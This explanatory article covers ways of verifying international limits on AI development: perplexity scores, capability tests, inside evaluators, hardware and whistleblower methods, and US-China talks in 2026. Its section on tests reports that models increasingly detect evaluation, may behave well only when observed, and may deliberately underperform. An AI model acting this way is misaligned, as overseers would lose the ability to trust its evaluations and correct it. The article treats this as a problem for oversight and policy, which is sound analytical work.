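Unlike FLOP, the score is hard to know before a run begins. The developer can forecast it from scaling laws, watch it fall during training and stop at the limit, but outsiders can't see any of this. Unless the developer releases the pretrained model for download, they depend on the developer to publish the score or let somebody else measure it.

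Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, soon reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, about the same as the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the statement, points out that the two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used the same test data and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data a special case.

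### What the score misses

Most companies use their own tokenizers, and this alone can change the score. For example, one tokenizer might cut a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens and another into 270. If two models using these tokenizers predict the whole file equally well, so that the logarithms of their probabilities add up to −270 in both cases, the first model scores 0.90 and the second 1.00. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although neither model is better. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens. Both models would then score about 0.39.

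Finding test data that suits everyone is harder. A company that trains on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, whatever else its model can do. Pachocki acknowledges a similar problem with OpenAI's older models, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on so little code that their scores on it would be a poor measure of their general ability. A developer could exploit this to stay within a limit by training on less of whatever the test contains. A shared test would also have to stay secret, or developers could train on it. But if the tester keeps the text, the developer has to hand over the model, which is worth far more than the text.

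The score also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Letting a model reason at length makes it much more capable without improving its log-perplexity. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal on benchmarks over that time, and Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the progress came from post-training and reasoning.

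GPT-4.5 seems to have scored clearly better than the models on either side of it. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, just as a compute threshold between the two would have.

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about trends in AI, suspects that OpenAI's measurement method produced the curve's shape. OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data, and it changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, possibly without correcting for the change. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an illusion but doesn't rule it out. He thinks the recent improvement in pretraining began with GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing the research, so an analyst counting chips might have expected some of the improvement.

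Nobody knows the lowest score a perfect model could reach (the floor), because nobody knows how much of the text is unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues found that the part of a Transformer's error above the floor shrinks with compute raised to the power of −0.093. Their models were tiny and used different text, so the following figures are only an illustration. Lowering log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 6 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.3, 29 times as much if it is 0.5, and nearly 500 times as much if it is 0.6. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, an agreement among companies to stop at 0.69 could allow anywhere from about one to three and a half more years of progress, depending on the floor.

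The score is also only loosely linked to any particular ability. Mowshowitz does not doubt that OpenAI's mathematical results arrived with a better pretrained model, but many other things were improving at the same time, so the lower score may not have caused them. Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS warn that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A model can learn to predict false statements as well as true ones. Pachocki himself says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. A limit on log-perplexity would therefore slow AI development in general, but a government that saw a model reach the limit would know only that something new was likely, not whether to worry about computer networks or pathogens.

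### Tests of dangerous abilities

A government that fears a specific danger can test AI models for it. Testers give a model tasks that resemble the danger, such as breaking into a computer network built for the test, and record how often it succeeds. The success rate reflects gains from better algorithms and data, as well as gains from reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning, which log-perplexity does not capture. Chip counts can miss any of these gains.

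Anyone can test a publicly available model. If it is open-weight, as many of the best Chinese models are, testers can download the weights and run as many tests as they like without the developer's knowledge. They can also retrain the model to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Testers can learn less from a closed model, because its safeguards may block the tasks they care about, and they need the developer's cooperation to get a version without those safeguards. They can't test an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

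Tests can underestimate a model if testers give it too little time to reason or poor tools. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models solved some tasks only at higher compute budgets, so a tester on a small budget would have underrated them. Tests also become less informative as models improve, because a model that passes every item could be slightly or vastly better than its predecessor. Pachocki observes that models had largely mastered the benchmarks of GPT-3's day by the time of GPT-4, and he thinks testers may not yet be looking for the abilities that come next.

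A newer problem is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to grow and the main methods of checking whether a model is safe to become less reliable. If a model behaves well only under observation, a test of its intentions is worthless. A test of its abilities also fails if the model deliberately does badly, whether because of its training or because its developer wanted a low score. Testers can try to draw out hidden abilities by training the model further on the task, but this takes time and access to the weights.

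Even an imperfect test can be better evidence than an unchanged hardware footprint. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 rivals have a dangerous capability. If tests catch 90 of the 100 and never raise a false alarm, the chance that a rival with a clean result is dangerous falls from 10% to 10 ÷ 910, or about 1%. If a third of the dangerous models hide what they can do and the tests catch 90% of the rest, they miss 40 models, and the chance falls to 40 ÷ 940, or about 4%. In the first case of that example, a year of flat hardware lowered the chance only to 8%.

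These figures assume that the rival has submitted its best model. A state that feared the result could submit last year's model or an early version of the new one, and a clean result would then mean very little. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, said the companies that build leading models may not know in advance when one will cross a limit. Tests of a finished model could therefore come after the dangerous step, whereas a compute limit applies before training starts.

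### People inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can check whether it has submitted its best model, because they can see what its own staff use. They can also measure algorithmic efficiency (A), which outsiders have to guess, from the company's records of how much compute each new method saved. METR's weeks at Anthropic showed that evaluators on such a visit can detect a doubling in the pace of progress that would not have appeared in a count of training compute.

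The company has to agree to all of this, and usually decides what the outside evaluators may publish, as Anthropic did. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has no inside information but strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report contains scores for Anthropic equivalent to the ones OpenAI published. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic to release them. He concedes that American securities law may prevent this for now, because Anthropic has just sold shares to the public and its communications are restricted until 14 December. After that, investors could still ask why such an important number was missing from the prospectus. Anthropic has said that it prefers capability tests to a perplexity limit, but Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a concrete alternative.

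An evaluator inside a company also learns only about that company. A state could welcome evaluators into its best-known laboratory while a military programme used the same methods elsewhere. If evaluators left after a few months, their estimate of A would soon be out of date. A government would need them to stay, and to work in every large laboratory. A state that rejects inspections of its data centres is unlikely to accept this.

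### How much of the research AI does

Some companies and evaluators also try to measure how much AI contributes to AI research. Useful indicators include how much code AI writes, how many research tasks it completes without help, how much compute a company uses to run it, and how staff rate their own productivity. If AI takes over much of the research, algorithms could soon improve faster on the same chips, so these indicators might give a warning before stronger models exist. Log-perplexity and capability tests can measure only existing models.

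All of these measures come from company records, so the company has to agree to share them, and a secret state project would reveal none of them. They are also only weakly related to what observers want to know. Anthropic's staff surveys and counts of code, for example, are poor guides to how fast the company as a whole is progressing.

Pachocki's more basic objection is that most such indicators track how far AI is replacing researchers across the whole development process, which he thinks misses the most important part, research on pretraining algorithms. If such research made up 5% of a company's tasks and AI took over all of it, the share of tasks done by AI would rise by at most five percentage points, and an observer might see nothing unusual. Yet if AI systems then found improvements as quickly as they have been solving mathematical problems, the company's effective compute could jump.

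The indicators may still become important in law. Dario Amodei's latest essay, according to Free Press Journal, proposes a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves as one of five principles for legislation. Enforcing the limit would require a way to measure that speed, and a company could appear to comply by recording less of the work as AI's.

### Six ways to check a rival's claims

Governments that distrust each other can rely on a company's reported score only if they know that it belongs to the right model and that no better model exists elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two parts. For declared work, a state has to show that its models came from the training it described and that they have the required properties, such as a low score on a test of how much they can help with weapons of mass destruction.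 For undeclared work, it has to account for all use of its known data centres and show that it has no hidden ones, including large numbers of chips scattered over many places.

The working paper, published through RAND without formal peer review, draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. It describes six ways to gather the evidence. Three of them use hardware:

- Security features inside the chips could keep a protected log of what each chip has calculated. They could leave the smallest margin of error, but both sides would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, and states might have to replace many existing ones.
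- Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the operator declared. Inspectors could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest need redesigned equipment around the chips.
- Sensors such as power meters could estimate how much computing a site has done in total, which would give inspectors an independent figure to use in compute accounting.

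The other three depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a protected, confidential way to report violations and a reason to use it. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. Intelligence agencies could spy without anyone's consent, but other countries would find it hard to check their claims.

Baker and colleagues think that each of the six methods, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others, so a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. That protection is weaker when one failure affects more than one method. For example, staff who are loyal enough not to report cheating will probably also lie in interviews. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the hardware methods until engineers have made substantial progress on a long list of problems, while whistleblower programmes and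 interviews could offer some assurance with little preparation.

The assurance that whistleblowers offer depends on how many people know about a violation. Suppose that 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it during a year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. It falls to 18% if only 20 people know, or if the state chooses the 200 so carefully that each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting. A secret project will tend to need fewer people as AI does more of its research, so this method becomes weaker as the danger grows.

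A researcher may know things that a power meter can't record, such as that a new training recipe has made a small cluster sufficient, or that the model the inspectors tested was not the best one. Interviews and whistleblowers are therefore the most direct check on algorithmic progress among the six, and the main way to enforce any restrictions on research. They also carry the greatest risk of abuse. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could misuse better lie detectors, and discuss how to protect whistleblowers from a state that wants to silence them. Such protection would be difficult to provide inside an authoritarian state's military laboratory.

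All six methods are meant for large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as ones that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They left out smaller projects to limit intrusion. But as algorithms improve, dangerous training runs could fall below that cutoff. Inspectors could test every model from the monitored data centres and still miss models trained on clusters below the cutoff, so even a system that measures capability directly would depend on how much hardware a dangerous capability requires.

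### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments would not settle how much certainty a government should demand. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, illustrates this with the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspectors to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the Americans wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

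Neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how many foreign inspectors, any of whom might be a spy, it would let in. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 tremors a year were ambiguous and five were secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 14% chance of catching at least one test with three visits and a 31% chance with seven. Seismic data would have helped them choose better than at random, but a government would still have to judge whether 31% was enough, which this kind of calculation can't settle.

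The article mainly argues that the same problem will be worse for AI, because solving one part of it aggravates another. Its example is a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance, so that neither takes the other by surprise. An inspector checking a declaration might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this, the inspector's government could learn how fast the other state can mobilise its computing power, which sites do secret work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even if inspectors reported only that a site had kept the rules, a series of these reports could show how often the laboratory runs experiments. Better AI tools would make cheating easier to detect, but would also extract more secrets from the same records, including those a state had handed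 over years before.

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that one reason arms control is rare is that when a state is open enough for another to trust it, the other also learns where to strike. Missile silos are comparatively easy to monitor because they are large, fixed, visible to satellites and good for little else. Biological weapons are hard to monitor because a tank that grows microbes for a vaccine or for beer could also grow them for an attack. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but it may serve customers, researchers and the military in the same week.

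The article proposes separating the evidence of compliance from the secrets, so that the inspected state can check exactly what the inspectors collected and kept. It adds that it is not yet known whether this can work against a hostile government.

Monitoring compute involves a trade-off between assurance and secrecy, and measuring capability directly makes it sharper. A log-perplexity score is a single number that reveals no algorithms, but it shows competitors how far ahead a company is. Pachocki says OpenAI hesitated to publish its scores for this reason. Test results could reveal which weapons a rival's models would be good at building or stopping. Evaluators inside a laboratory offer the most assurance, but they would also learn nearly everything worth stealing.

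One possible compromise would use computers that both sides have inspected and guard together. The developer would load its model, the tester would load a secret test, and the computers would output only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues list small shared clusters of this kind among the things nobody has built yet. The tester would still want proof that the model on the machine was the one the developer used, which would again mean examining the data centres.

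A state would also need a reason to accept any of this. The War on the Rocks article points out that early warning appeals to a state that expects to be surprised. A state that thinks its lead could become a permanent advantage would lose by giving its rival notice. By that reasoning, the United States has less to gain than China, since American models are ahead. But the lead might not last, and American officials would have to judge from the outside whether it was lasting, using methods they know are unreliable.

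### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far chosen measures that reveal very little. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue".

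The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. Sharing methods would help each side test its own models properly, but neither would have to reveal its results, so neither would learn much about how close the other was to a dangerous capability. The direct line would reveal more, but only after something had gone wrong and only if the state concerned used it.

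Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restriction.

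It is unclear whether the dialogue has continued. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round would take place on 27 November. Shortly before then, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should move on to what developers must do before they release a system. But in early December, Free Press Journal, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

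Senior Chinese scientists at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls from Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to slow down, but saw room for cooperation on safety. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen, wants restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such a rule would require testing what a model can do, because counting chips could not show whether a system met that description. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed the smaller step of having the two countries agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they have to report.
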